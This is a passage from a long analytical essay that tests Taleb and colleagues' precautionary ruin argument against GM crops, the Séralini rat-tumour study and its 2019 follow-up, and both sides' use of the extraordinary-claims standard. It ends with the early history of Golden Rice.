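Taleb and colleagues use one in 10,000 as their example of a small risk. At that risk per exposure, the chance of ruin is about 63 percent after 10,000 exposures and 99 percent after about 46,000. People end up accepting all of them because each looks reasonable by itself. Read and Burnham, in *Risky Business*, call ruin a "statistical certainty" if the ruinous activity continues.

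The calculation assumes that the chance of ruin is the same for every release, but it may fall as people gain experience. If each release of a new GM crop taught breeders and regulators enough to make the next one 1 percent less dangerous, the total chance of ruin would never rise above 1 percent, however many crops they released. Ruin is certain in the long run only if the chances from each release add up to infinity. They would still do so if the risk fell to half its original level at the second release, a third at the third and so on, but the total chance of ruin would then reach 63 percent only after a number of releases more than 4,000 digits long.

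"One in 10,000" can also mean two different things. If a revolver has 10,000 chambers and one bullet, and players spin the cylinder before every shot, anyone who keeps playing will almost certainly die. If a sealed revolver is either fully loaded or empty, with one chance in 10,000 that it is loaded, the total risk stays at one in 10,000 however many times someone fires it, because it kills on the first shot or never.

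| Exposures | Same chance every time | Chance falls 1% each time | Loaded or empty from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 46,000 | 99% | 1% | 0.01% |

Much of the doubt about GM crops is like the doubt about the sealed revolver. Scientists disagree about whether moving a gene between species can cause global ruin at all, and that uncertainty doesn't compound with every new crop. Some of the risk might compound, since each new gene is different. Taleb and colleagues don't say whether one exposure is a new gene, a field or a growing season, so nobody can tell where the world falls in the table.

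They are right, though, that a clean record proves less than it seems to. If each exposure carried a one in 10,000 chance of ruin, the world would still get through 10,000 exposures unharmed 37 percent of the time. They compare citing the record to calling a giant game of Russian roulette safe because the last player survived. In 2017 Read and O'Riordan, in *The precautionary principle under fire*, added that twenty years of GM crops is "no time at all" on an ecological timescale. Three decades of planting are evidence against dangers that would have appeared quickly, but much weaker evidence against slow ones.

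### Why nuclear power and vaccines are exempt

The authors reserve their rule for risks that are both systemic, meaning that the damage can spread everywhere, and fat-tailed, meaning that a single event can outweigh all the others together. Wealth is fat-tailed, because one person can own more than the poorest two billion, while body weight is thin-tailed, because nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. Connections between places tend to make losses fat-tailed, as in 2008, when failures at some banks brought down others.

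| Case | The authors' reasoning | Their advice |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing the road | One death doesn't cause others | Ordinary care |
| Small-scale nuclear power | An accident may be severe, but the damage is local and well studied | Weigh costs and benefits |
| Large-scale nuclear power | Unseen risks might stop being local | Apply the principle |
| Vaccines, and antibiotics on a limited scale | No systemic risk | Don't apply the principle |
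| GM crops | They spread through ecosystems and the food supply | Severe limits |

The exemption for nuclear power is consistent if readers grant that reactor accidents stay local. The exemption for vaccines is harder to defend. Taleb and colleagues call GM food a systemic risk to health because nearly everyone eats it, but health workers vaccinate most of the world's children. If wide use were enough to make a risk systemic, vaccines would qualify too. If the harm has to spread by itself, an illness caused by eating GM maize wouldn't qualify, because the patient couldn't pass it to a neighbour. Antibiotics would qualify under either test, since doctors use them worldwide and resistant bacteria spread. This objection doesn't apply to Taleb and colleagues' concern about ecosystems, because plants do reproduce and cross.

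Taleb and colleagues' view of scientific doubt is more persuasive. They argue that distrust of climate models, often given as a reason for governments to do less about the climate, is a reason to do more, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely. Suppose a forecast puts some result at +2 on a scale where ruin begins at −10, with a typical error of 3. On a bell curve, the chance of ruin is about 3 in 100,000. If the model is less reliable and the typical error is 4, the chance rises to about 130 in 100,000, although the forecast is still +2. A very good result also becomes more likely, but a system that has already collapsed can't benefit from it.

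This reasoning works when doubt widens a forecast in both directions, but not when the doubt is about whether the proposed route to ruin exists. Someone who suspects that the authors have misjudged how crops spread has reason to think ruin less likely than they do. Forecasts of farming without GM crops are also uncertain, so more doubt makes that future riskier too.

### The trouble with infinite cost

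If ruin is infinitely bad, even a single one-in-10,000 chance of it is unacceptable, so there is no need to calculate how the risk grows with repetition. In *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs*, the neurologist Steven Novella (2014) tests this reasoning by imagining an experiment that would give the world cheap, clean fusion power if it succeeded, but that has a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating a black hole that swallows the Earth. He would run the experiment despite that risk.

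If ruin is a finite loss, one chance in a trillion of killing 8 billion people amounts to less than a hundredth of one expected death, while air pollution kills millions of people every year. Even if counting future generations made the loss a million times greater, the expected toll would be about 8,000. Taleb and colleagues could reply that nobody takes just one such gamble. But if people took Novella's one-in-a-trillion gamble every day, the chance of ruin would take about 1.9 billion years to reach one half. If the daily chance were one in 10,000, it would take about 19 years. Treating ruin as an infinite loss erases this difference between the two gambles, which is the one that matters most.

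Novella also asks whether a small harm counts as infinite just because it is permanent. The extinction of a rare beetle is permanent, but few people would give up every possible benefit to prevent it. Read and O'Riordan partly concede the point. They think the Rio Declaration's phrase "serious or irreversible" was unfortunate, since it might imply a duty to prevent trivial harms that can't be undone.

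Treating ruin as infinitely bad also rules out banning GM crops. Suppose a new disease attacks wheat and only a transferred gene can stop it. Under a ban, the disease causes a famine, which leads to a nuclear war that ends civilisation. This is far-fetched, but its probability isn't zero, so the expected harm of a ban is also infinite. Both choices then look equally bad, and the rule can't be used to choose between them.

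If ruin has an infinite cost, any chance of it above zero is worth worrying about. The paper avoids this conclusion in practice by treating some chances as zero. It argues that ordinary natural events are safe enough to ignore because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for 3 billion years. It also says that a rise in the chance of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ is nothing to worry about. Using a threshold like this is sensible, but the argument against GM crops then needs a reason to think that their chance of causing ruin is above the threshold, not just that ruin is possible.

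The same gap appears in Taleb and colleagues' answer to what they call the Loch Ness fallacy. Critics say that by the paper's reasoning, people should act as if the Loch Ness monster exists, because nobody has proved that it doesn't. Taleb and colleagues reply that the monster doesn't affect any decision at hand, and that it could only harm people in the lake, so there is no risk of ruin. This reply doesn't answer the general objection, because a critic can imagine a monster that would destroy the world if anyone disturbed it. To dismiss that monster, Taleb and colleagues would have to say that it is too implausible to take seriously, which is what their critics say about ruin from GM crops.

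A similar objection compares the argument to Pascal's wager that an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth believing in God even if his existence is unlikely. Philosophers have long replied to Pascal that many possible gods could offer infinite rewards for conflicting beliefs. The authors' project page links to a note denying that their principle has anything to do with the wager. They can fairly say that they start from how connected systems fail, not from whatever anyone can imagine, but this helps only if GM crops really fail in that way.

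Some decision theorists have since tried to keep the priority on avoiding catastrophe without using infinite values. Their rule is to always choose the option with the smallest chance of catastrophe and use ordinary gains only to break ties. This removes the paralysis, because the rule can rank two options that both carry some chance of ruin. It keeps the drawback behind Peterson's incoherence argument, though, unless they ignore very small differences in risk. Anyone applying the rule to GM crops has to estimate whether ruin is more likely with them or without them, and needs biologists to do so.

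### Do transferred genes spread or fail in a special way?

Taleb and colleagues give several reasons for thinking that GM crops could cause ruin. The plants can cross with wild relatives, after which nobody can separate the new genes from the old. Farmers grow a few crops over enormous areas, so a failure could be widespread. Most importantly, genetic engineers can insert a gene from a distant species and have it growing on several continents within a few years, whereas traditional breeders made small changes and watched the results over generations, so a bad variety died out locally.

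The biologist Trevor Charles asked for evidence for several of these claims. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *Response to review by Trevor Charles*, answered with a report on documented escapes of transferred genes. They also compared GM crops to invasive species, which do damage because they arrive where nothing has evolved alongside them. They argued that a GM plant is new everywhere, whereas an invasive plant has a native habitat.

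In *The nonsensical GMO pseudo-category and a precautionary rabbit hole*, a letter in *Nature Biotechnology*, Tagliabue (2015) replied that no crop can spread uncontrollably across the planet. Most crops survive poorly without farmers. Maize can't scatter its own seeds, for example, although oilseed rape grows wild along roadsides. In Reason's *GMO Alarmist Nassim Taleb Backs Out of Debate. I Refute Him Anyway*, the journalist Ronald Bailey accepted that transferred genes reach wild plants and that crossing with crops can produce hardier weeds or occasionally drive a rare plant extinct. But he pointed out that genes from conventional crops do this too, and that neither outcome would come close to ending life on Earth.

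Taleb and colleagues are right that modified genes can spread, but spread alone would not cause ruin. A gene for weedkiller tolerance gives a wild plant no advantage where nobody sprays. A gene for drought tolerance might help it more, which worries the botanist Tomas. If he is right, farmers in dry regions could face a bad weed for decades, with no way to recall it. That is a good reason to ask for tests, but the crops and the grass would both survive.

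Parrott Lab, a plant genetics group at the University of Georgia, tried to describe how ruin might happen. A gene would have to make one crop so attractive that the whole world planted it, and then a new disease would have to destroy it everywhere. The group answers that no variety grows well everywhere, because temperature, soil and day length differ, and that hardly any plant disease thrives in all climates. It adds that a conventional crop could fail in the same way. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15 percent of the American maize harvest after breeders had given most hybrids the same vulnerable trait, without any gene transfer. Seed companies replaced the hybrids and harvests recovered. The episode supports the worry about uniform crops, but not the claim that genetic engineering makes them ruinous.

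Tagliabue also objects that GM crops have too little in common to share one risk. One maize variety tolerates a weedkiller because engineers added a gene, while another tolerates a different weedkiller because breeders used chemicals or radiation to cause mutations. Taleb and colleagues would ban only the first. They cite syrup, oil and starch to show that GM maize reaches everyone, but these products are the same whether they come from GM or ordinary maize. In *The necessary "GMO" denialism and scientific consensus*, Tagliabue also calls it a misjudgement to claim that gene transfer is always safe, since developers have discarded many unsatisfactory GM products.

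The authors have also changed their definition of a genetically modified organism. In their reply to Charles, they included any organism with genes altered in a targeted way to produce an intended effect, which would cover most gene-edited crops. Their project page, which in September 2026 still described the paper as under revision, says they mean only transgenics, plants with genes transferred from other organisms. Under that definition, the argument doesn't apply to the edited plants without foreign genes that the European Union has just made easier to sell.

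The reply to Charles discusses a 2004 ranking in which an American National Academy of Sciences committee ordered twelve breeding methods by how likely they were to cause unintended genetic effects. Three of the four riskiest were forms of genetic engineering, as Taleb and colleagues stress. But mutation breeding, a conventional method, was ranked the riskiest of all, and bacterial gene transfer between close relatives was ranked less risky than ordinary crossing between close relatives. Taleb and colleagues respond that a ranking by effects on ecosystems might be different, which is possible. The ranking still suggests that the distance between the species matters as well as the method.

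### Carpenters and roulette wheels

Taleb and colleagues have a general answer to biologists, which they call the carpenter fallacy. To understand a gambler's chances at roulette, people consult an expert on probability, not the carpenter who built the wheel. Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, liked the line when he discussed the paper on his blog in 2015, though he said he felt "unmoored" in the debate. He also sympathized with treating GM crops differently from dangers that strike people one at a time, because a failure could harm everyone at once. But he was wary of appeals to near-certainty and the burden of proof, because people who make them often consider only one side of a bet.

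The line about the carpenter works for a wheel whose slots everyone can count. An expert on probability can calculate how soon a gambler will go broke if one slot in 10,000 takes everything, but whether the wheel has such a slot depends on how it was built. Several of Gelman's readers made the same objection. Bailey argues more harshly that if an activity will eventually cause ruin, then ruin will eventually follow, but that the authors simply assume growing GM crops is such an activity.

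The authors respond that they don't need evidence of harm, because evidence of ruin would come too late. Evidence of the ruin itself would, but some of the steps leading to it could be observed earlier. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid end a civilisation, yet they can measure asteroids, plot their paths and estimate how much damage an impact would do. Similarly, researchers can measure how often a gene from GM crops reaches wild plants, whether it helps those plants, and what the plants crowd out.

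Taleb and colleagues do cite studies of harm, including one that reported pesticides associated with GM food in the blood of pregnant women. In Genetic Literacy Project's *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb's odd views on GMOs*, Ropeik, a risk consultant, observes that none of these studies is evidence of ruin. Even if the findings held up, they would justify only ordinary regulation.

### Famine, bans and tests

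Supporters of GM crops often say that a ban would leave people hungry. Taleb and colleagues dismiss this as a red herring. They compare it to urging the poor to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, as Taleb had already done in a 2013 letter to the environmentalist Stewart Brand, part of *The Artangel Longplayer Letters*. They attribute hunger mainly to bad economic and farming policies, and say that the United States turns more than 40 percent of its maize into ethanol, enough grain to feed two-thirds of a billion people.

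Their claim about policy is a fair reply to anyone who says that only GM crops can prevent famine. It doesn't show that a ban would do no harm, but the ruin argument doesn't depend on that, since a famine that humanity survives is a finite loss. Bailey reverses the roulette comparison, saying that poor farmers already face a gun loaded with hunger, disease and exhausting work, and that better crops would remove some of the bullets. The comparisons conflict because Taleb and colleagues count only risks that could kill everyone.

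Even on that narrow count, a ban has risks of its own. Novella points out that without GM crops, farmers would depend more on other methods, some of which may be more dangerous. They might clear more land or use more insecticide. *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper* (Forrester, 2019) draws on the physicist David Deutsch to argue that staying with existing knowledge is also a gamble, because it contains mistakes that could prove disastrous. Forrester cites the Black Death, which killed 30 to 60 percent of Europeans, as evidence that natural evolution doesn't keep harm within bounds. Taleb and his co-authors could answer that Europe recovered, so the plague wasn't ruin. They rely heavily on nature's long record of avoiding ruin, but that record is weaker evidence than it looks, because people could only observe it if life had survived so far.

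Taleb and colleagues warn that new interventions against a threat tend to create new threats, and they prefer to remove the cause of the danger. That approach suits a crop that nobody has planted yet. But farmers already grow GM crops over a huge area, and replacing all that seed quickly would be a sudden change imposed from above on a connected food system. By Taleb and colleagues' own reasoning, it would be safer to replace the seed slowly and in different ways in different places.

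Another problem with the demand for near-certainty is that it requires evidence while blocking the means to collect it. Read and O'Riordan say that people wouldn't board an aircraft that only 99 percent of experts considered safe, and that American regulators require more than 99.99 percent safety. They are right that the standard should rise with the stakes, although their comparison confuses the share of experts who agree with the share of flights that land. Airlines can meet the standard because engineers test aircraft. For GM crops, Read and O'Riordan want long-term ecological studies but say it is hard to see how anyone could carry them out safely. The French campaign group Attac's demand for a total absence of risk has the same problem.

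Beard and Polfer (2017), writing from a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human existence, conclude in *Should We Be Worried About GMOs?* that precaution about GM crops goes too far, because it overlooks benefits and ways to reduce the risks, and also not far enough, because it misses where systemic danger comes from. They want regulators to ask what role any new organism might play in wider systems and how farmers would grow it. For the drought-proof wheat, regulators would ask whether the gene would help wild grass and how much of a region's harvest would depend on one variety. They would ask the same questions about a conventionally bred wheat that was about to be planted across half a continent.

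## How both sides of the crop dispute use the extraordinary-claims argument

Most people in the crop dispute argue about smaller claims than global ruin, such as that a food causes cancer or that a seed will end hunger, and complain that the other side hasn't produced enough evidence. Defenders of GM crops quote Sagan's maxim against claims of harm, and opponents demand the same standard of evidence for promised benefits.

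### Teapots and dragons

People often asked the scientist Layla Katiraee for a paper proving that GM foods are safe. In *Why no one will ever "prove that GMOs are safe"*, an essay for the pro-biotechnology website Biofortified, Katiraee (2015) answers that nobody could write such a paper, even about water. A researcher can test only a narrow question, such as whether people who drink a few cups of San Francisco tap water a day get more breast cancer than average. She therefore starts from the null hypothesis, that one thing does not affect another, and expects anyone who disagrees to supply evidence. She quotes Sagan and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who imagined a teapot orbiting the Sun that no telescope could detect. Nobody could disprove the teapot, but that is no reason to believe in it. She calls the claim that we don't know enough about GM crops "idle speculation".

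Katiraee is right that nobody can prove a food harmless in every respect, and that someone who says GM maize causes autism must provide evidence. But the null hypothesis is a starting point for a statistical test, not an estimate of probability. A toxicologist testing whether a new solvent damages the liver starts by assuming it doesn't, even if she thinks damage is quite likely. A defender of GM crops needs evidence that a harm is improbable to call the claim extraordinary. Katiraee's evidence is decades of studies and the lack of a credible way for the crops to cause the diseases in question.

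A reader of the essay replied that some GM foods could plausibly do harm, and mentioned a maize containing the insecticidal protein Cry9C. American regulators had approved it only for animal feed, because they couldn't exclude an allergy risk, but it got into human food. Katiraee agreed that such risks exist and are the reason for testing, and that "GMOs are safe" and "GMOs cause harm" are both too broad to test. The maxim works much better on specific claims, because they can have a prior probability.

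### Feeding the world

Fagan, Antoniou and Robinson (2014) say that "inflated claims" about GM crops prompted them to write *GMO Myths and Truths*, a long critique of the technology. They list promises of higher yields, less pesticide, better nutrition and an end to hunger, and argue that no GM crop has delivered them sustainably. They quote the food writer Mark Bittman, who said that "feeding the world" might as well be "a marketing slogan for Big Ag". In their view, farmers already grow enough for everyone, and people go hungry because they lack money or land.

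The best evidence for critics of GM crops comes from Africa. The Kenyan scientist Florence Wambugu said that a virus-resistant GM sweet potato doubled harvests, and *Forbes* named her among a handful of people who would "reinvent the future". In later field trials, ordinary sweet potatoes yielded more than the GM plants, which caught the virus. Promoters of a virus-resistant cassava spoke of yields up to ten times higher, but the plants lost their resistance. On the Makhathini Flats in South Africa, about 3,000 smallholders were growing Bt cotton by 2001, but only 700 delivered any cotton in 2004.

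A tenfold yield is an extraordinary claim, so these critics were right to want strong evidence for it. They go too far when they write that GM crops "do not increase yield". That is true of yield potential, the harvest a plant can give in ideal conditions, but the Bangladeshi eggplant trial showed that it is false in fields with many insect pests. The critics are also right that a larger world harvest would not end hunger by itself, but they overlook what a poor farmer gains by losing less of her crop to caterpillars.

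### Two hundred rats

The most famous evidence of harm comes from a study by a French team led by the molecular biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini. A journal published the study in September 2012 and retracted it in November 2013, and another journal later reprinted it as *Republished study* (Séralini, Clair and colleagues, 2014). The team tested NK603, a Monsanto maize that tolerates the glyphosate weedkiller Roundup, on 200 rats for two years. Monsanto's own trial had lasted 90 days.

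The team divided the rats into ten groups, each with ten males and ten females. Three groups ate GM maize as 11, 22 or 33 percent of their diet. Three ate the same percentages of GM maize from crops sprayed with Roundup. Three ate ordinary maize and drank water containing Roundup, and one control group ate ordinary maize and drank plain water. The team reported liver and kidney damage, and two to three times as many deaths among treated females as among control females. Pictures of rats with enormous tumours appeared around the world. According to Nicole (2012), in *A Closer Look at GE Corn Findings*, journalists who wanted the paper early had to agree not to consult anyone else about it, so the first reports could not include outside criticism.

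The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) judged the study's design and statistics too weak to use. *Conflicts of interests, confidentiality and censorship in health risk assessment*, the Séralini team's own account, says that the editor who retracted the paper found no fraud and no incorrect data, but called some results inconclusive. That is an odd reason to retract a paper, since journals often publish inconclusive results. The editor who reprinted the paper said that reprinting it implied no judgement of its content. Readers therefore have to look at the numbers, here for females with mammary tumours.

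| Females with mammary tumours, out of ten | Lowest dose | Middle dose | Highest dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM maize, unsprayed | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| GM maize, sprayed with Roundup | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Roundup in drinking water | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Control group (only one) | 5 | | |

All nine treated groups did worse than the control group, but these are not nine separate confirmations, because the team compared every group with the same ten rats. If those ten were lucky, every treated group would look bad. In all, 77 of the 100 females developed mammary tumours. If the treatments did nothing, a random ten of those 100 would include five or fewer with tumours about one time in 20. But the team examined 34 organs and measured 56 other quantities, most of them repeatedly, so a few mildly surprising results like this were almost certain to occur by chance.

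Critics objected to the use of Sprague-Dawley rats because untreated females often develop mammary tumours. Fagan and colleagues correctly reply that toxicologists routinely use the strain and that Monsanto used it too. The strain is not a mistake in itself, but if half of the untreated animals develop tumours, a researcher needs large groups to detect an increase. International guidelines ask for 50 rats of each sex per group in a cancer study. Séralini and colleagues answer that they designed a toxicity study and had no reason to expect tumours. That explains the small groups, but it doesn't make the tumour counts more informative, and they wrote that larger trials must "confirm or refute" the trend.

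Fagan and colleagues quote another defence, from the mathematicians Paul Deheuvels and Peter Saunders. Small groups make it easy to miss a real effect, so Saunders argues that finding one anyway is "if anything more convincing, not less". This is a mistake, because a positive result from a larger trial is stronger evidence. Suppose a treatment raises the share of rats with tumours from 50 to 80 percent. A trial with ten rats in each group would detect the increase about 30 percent of the time, and one with 50 rats in each group about 90 percent of the time. If the treatment did nothing, either trial would raise a false alarm about 5 percent of the time. A positive result is therefore about 6 times as likely with the effect as without it in the small trial, and about 18 times as likely in the large one.

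### The larger trials

The European Commission paid for a follow-up. *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies* (Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues, 2019) reports two 90-day trials and one two-year trial of the same maize. The team used Wistar Han rats, which develop fewer tumours spontaneously, and put 50 males and 50 females in each group of the cancer study. Coded feed batches hid which diet was which. Benign mammary tumours appeared in 13 of 50 control females, 16 of 49 that ate 33 percent GM maize, and 14 of 50 that ate the same share of sprayed GM maize. The team found no increase in tumours that it could attribute to the maize.

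Of the 50 males on the highest dose of sprayed maize, 27 died early, against 18 of the control males. Chance alone would produce an excess this large only about 3 percent of the time. But the trial compared four GM diets with the control diet in each sex, and with eight comparisons, chance would produce at least one result this unusual about one time in five. Females on the same diet did better than their controls, with 17 early deaths against 24. Pituitary tumours were the most common cause of early death in the males, but they were no more frequent on the GM diet (29 rats) than on the control diet (31). Anyone who repeats the trial should look at male deaths again. The excess among males doesn't support the 2012 paper, which reported the largest rise in deaths among females.

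The follow-up leaves some of the 2012 claims untested. Steinberg and colleagues did not give any rats Roundup in their water, though the groups that drank it had the most mammary tumours in the 2012 study. Whether glyphosate causes cancer is therefore a question for research on the weedkiller itself. The team also found traces of GM material in the control feed. These traces could have hidden a danger only if they did about as much harm as a diet of one-third GM maize.

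### How far the rats should move a reader

A reader estimating how likely it is that a new claim of harm from a GM crop is true should start from similar claims. Séralini's laboratory had already re-analysed company data on approved maize varieties twice and reported signs of harm. According to *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops*, EFSA reviewed both re-analyses and still considered the maize safe. In the late 1990s the biochemist Árpád Pusztai reported changes in the guts of rats that ate a GM potato, which *Science, safety, and trust* calls the most renowned of the early feeding studies. Official audits followed, and his institute ended his employment. A reader who counts these cases might give a new claim a 1 percent chance of being true. A more distrustful reader might compare it with cases in which makers of industrial chemicals wrongly called them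 safe, and start at 10 or even 50 percent.

The table uses a likelihood ratio of 6 for the 2012 paper, which is generous given how many things the team measured. If GM maize doubled the rate of mammary tumours, there would be only about a one-in-ten chance that neither of the two highest-dose groups in the larger trial showed the increase. Neither did, which divides the odds of such an effect by about ten.

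| Chance that the maize causes tumours, before any rat trial | After the 2012 paper | After the 2019 paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 40% | 6% |
| 50% | 86% | 38% |

Even the least worried reader should have wanted a larger trial after the 2012 paper, because a 6 percent chance that a common food causes cancer is worth investigating. But 6 percent was far too low to conclude that the food was poisoning people. The most distrustful reader could reasonably still be worried in 2019, but one more trial of the same quality and with the same result would lower that reader's estimate from 38 percent to about 6.

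### Errors on both sides

People sometimes treat a claim as extraordinary because they don't like it. In Scientific American's *GM Foods on Trial*, the plant biologist Robert Goldberg sums up the fears he has to answer as "Frankenstein monsters, things crawling out of the lab". In the same article, his colleague David Williams makes the much more modest claim that an inserted gene can silence its neighbours or change over generations, and that testing might miss the result. Whether this ever makes a food harmful is open to argument, but ridiculing the claim only protects the established view, as Deming warned.

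Other people ask for evidence that no harm is possible. In *GM crops*, a rebuttal for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, Robinson (2015) writes that Americans' health has worsened since GM foods arrived in the 1990s and that a link "cannot be ruled out". Mobile phones and bottled water also spread during those years, so the timing alone cannot rule out a link with them either.

Robinson also says that nobody has monitored the health of people who eat GM foods, so no effects could have shown up. The geneticist Alan McHughen tells Scientific American that "if GM corn were that toxic, someone would have noticed by now". McHughen is right about immediate harm. If GM maize made people ill within hours, doctors would have noticed, so the lack of reports is strong evidence that it doesn't. Robinson is right about slower, less obvious harm. If GM maize raised the rate of a common cancer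 by a tenth after 30 years, in a country that didn't label GM food, nobody would connect the two, so the lack of reports is almost no evidence against such an effect. Her point also undermines her remark about worsening health, because if nobody has monitored people who eat GM foods, the general trend is not evidence that those foods cause harm.

*Strategic science translation in emerging science* reports a review of feeding trials with glyphosate-resistant soybeans. The review concluded that companies had often tested unsprayed crops. Such a trial can show that the added gene is harmless, but it cannot show whether weedkiller residues are.

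Fagan and colleagues conclude that "hypothetical benefits" are not worth "the known risks" and that society should move on from GM crops. Doubt about the benefits alone can't justify rejecting the technology, and it doesn't turn an unproven harm into a known one. Their argument therefore depends on the risks, and they present the rat study as the most thorough ever done on a GM food.

Supporters of GM crops often treat success with one crop as evidence for the whole technology. The economist David Zilberman tells Scientific American that GM seed has raised the output of maize, cotton and soybeans by 20 to 30 percent, then says that GM crops could grow in dry and salty land. Most of that gain came from insect-resistant crops, which provide no evidence about salt tolerance. Writing for Knight Science Journalism in 2014, Paul Raeburn criticised the similar "blanket assertion" that two decades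 of research have shown agricultural biotechnology to be safe and effective. The writer who made it had linked to a 2010 National Research Council report on American farms, which found substantial benefits but added that they "have not been universal" and that some might decline. Opponents generalise from failures when they infer from a failed sweet potato and a failed cassava that genetic modification is "destined to fail".

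Funding is a good reason to examine a study closely, but it can't replace the examination. Robinson cites a review of 94 studies of GM food. All 41 with an author who worked for the industry reached a favourable conclusion, compared with 39 of the other 53. If both kinds of study had the same chance of a favourable result, 41 out of 41 would happen about three times in a million. The difference could come from bias, unpublished unfavourable results, or companies testing only crops they had already screened. A reader should give the industry's studies less weight, but nearly three-quarters of the independent ones were favourable too. Defenders of GM crops also judge research by its author's affiliations when they point out that Séralini is a campaigner. *Advocacy Science* correctly notes that he chairs the scientific board of CRIIGEN, an organisation that questions genetic engineering, but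 the size of his control group matters just as much whether or not he is a campaigner.

Robinson argues that campaigners' studies deserve more trust because a false alarm is hard to produce, and asks how a finding of diseased organs could be "invented out of nothing". Such findings can arise by chance when researchers make many comparisons. In the two-year trial, Steinberg and colleagues made 1,248 comparisons of blood, urine and organ weights between GM-fed rats and control rats, and 71 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 62. A researcher who reported only the 71 could publish alarming results without falsifying any data.

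### Four checks for fair use

Someone who wants to call a claim extraordinary can avoid most of these errors with four checks:

1. State the exact claim, including the crop, the effect and its size.
2. Name the class of similar claims and find out how they fared.
3. Say in advance what evidence would be enough.
4. Apply the same standard to the opposite claim.

The claim for the Kenyan sweet potato was that a gene for virus resistance would double the harvest on small farms. That is possible only where the virus destroys half of the ordinary crop, which researchers could have checked before planting anything. Similar crops have a mixed record. Virus-resistant GM papaya works well in Hawaii, but most GM crops meant for African smallholders have disappointed. One chance in ten seems a fair starting estimate, as for Anna's wheat, and two independent successes in farmers' fields would again have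 made the claim very likely. Instead, the claim failed in field trials.

The opposing claim is that ordinary breeding does better. Fagan and colleagues say that a Ugandan breeding programme's virus-resistant sweet potato raised yields by roughly 100 percent. That gain is as large as the one Wambugu promised, yet they give no details of the trials behind it. Conventional breeders may have a better record with virus resistance, which would justify a higher starting estimate, but the Ugandan variety still needs the same kind of trials in farmers' fields.

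The rat study's claim of harm is that a diet containing at least 11 percent NK603 maize doubles the rate of large tumours in rats over two years. "GM food causes cancer" is a much broader claim, which no trial of one maize could establish. Earlier reports that approved GM foods harmed rats have not held up well, but the record is short. Robinson notes that when the French food safety agency looked in 2012 for other long-term studies of glyphosate-tolerant crops, it found only two. The evidence might be enough if trials in two laboratories, each with 50 rats of each sex in every group, found an increase in the same kind of tumour. The Commission's trial was large enough to count as one of these trials, and it found no increase.

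The opposite claim, that rats can eat NK603 all their lives without harm, also had weak evidence before 2019. Monsanto's trial lasted 90 days, too short for tumours that take a year to grow, and took blood measurements from ten rats of each sex per group, the same number as Séralini. Robinson cites an analysis that applied EFSA's objections to both sides' studies and found that they met or failed the criteria to a similar extent. She takes this as a reason to accept Séralini's study, but it is an equally good reason to think that neither trial could settle whether the maize causes cancer. Until 2019, defenders could fairly say that nobody had good evidence of tumours, but not that feeding trials had shown lifelong safety. The two-year trial now supports that stronger claim for this maize, in Wistar rats, with one spraying of Roundup in the growing season.

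## What it costs to wait

The European Commission's researchers published their rat trial seven years after the study they were checking. Farmers and shoppers lost little from the wait, because they went on growing and eating the maize. When a ministry holds a crop back until there is better evidence, some people go without any benefits it would have brought. Critics of precaution say nobody counts these people, and their main example is Golden Rice.

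### The promise of 2000

Rice plants make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, in their leaves but not in the part of the grain that people eat. Children who live mostly on white rice can run short of vitamin A, and a severe shortage can blind or kill them. In January 2000, Ye, Al-Babili and colleagues reported in *Engineering the provitamin A (beta-carotene) biosynthetic pathway into (carotenoid-free) rice endosperm* that added genes had restarted beta-carotene production in the grain, which turns it yellow. The senior scientist was Ingo Potrykus of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich.

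Leff (2000) wrote in the trade newsletter *BioWorld* that 1 to 2 million children a year died for lack of vitamin A, and that the poor nutritive value of white rice was "about to change". *Biofortified β-carotene rice improves vitamin A intake* cites a more recent estimate of 157,000 deaths a year among children under five. The difference probably reflects both fewer deaths and better counting.

In *Disembedding grain*, Stone and Glover (2016) explain why Golden Rice became famous when it was still only a laboratory result. Monsanto's introduction of GM foods in Europe had just gone disastrously, and the industry wanted a crop that plainly helped the poor. *Time* put Golden Rice on its cover, and an industry council with a quarter of a billion dollars to spend advertised it in *The New York Times*. Years later the biotechnologist Roger Beachy said that the rice had helped "save many, many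 lives", though no farmer was growing it. Such claims embarrassed the breeders who were still trying to make the rice work.

### How much vitamin A the rice supplies

Opponents of Golden Rice first argued that it provided too little vitamin A. The Indian activist Vandana Shiva, whose figures appear in *Genetically Modified Plants*, calculated that an adult would have to eat 2.27 kilograms a day to get enough. Greenpeace put the figure for a two-year-old at about 3 kilograms. These calculations assumed that people would get no vitamin A from anything else, but the opponents had a point about the first version, which contained only 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram. Later versions contained up to 35 micrograms.

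*Golden Rice is an effective source of vitamin A* (2009) reports how much of the rice's beta-carotene the body can use. Guangwen Tang and colleagues grew the rice in heavy water to label its beta-carotene, then traced it in five healthy adult volunteers, who made one unit of vitamin A from every 3.8 units of beta-carotene. In 2012 the team reported a trial with Chinese children aged six to eight, who needed only 2.3 units. Half a cup of the rice a day would have given them about 60 percent of the vitamin A that China recommends at that age.

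The journal retracted the children's trial in July 2015 because Tang and colleagues could not show that a local ethics committee had properly approved it, or that every family had seen the full consent form. The journal did not accuse them of inventing data. Readers who set the trial aside can still use the adults' ratio.

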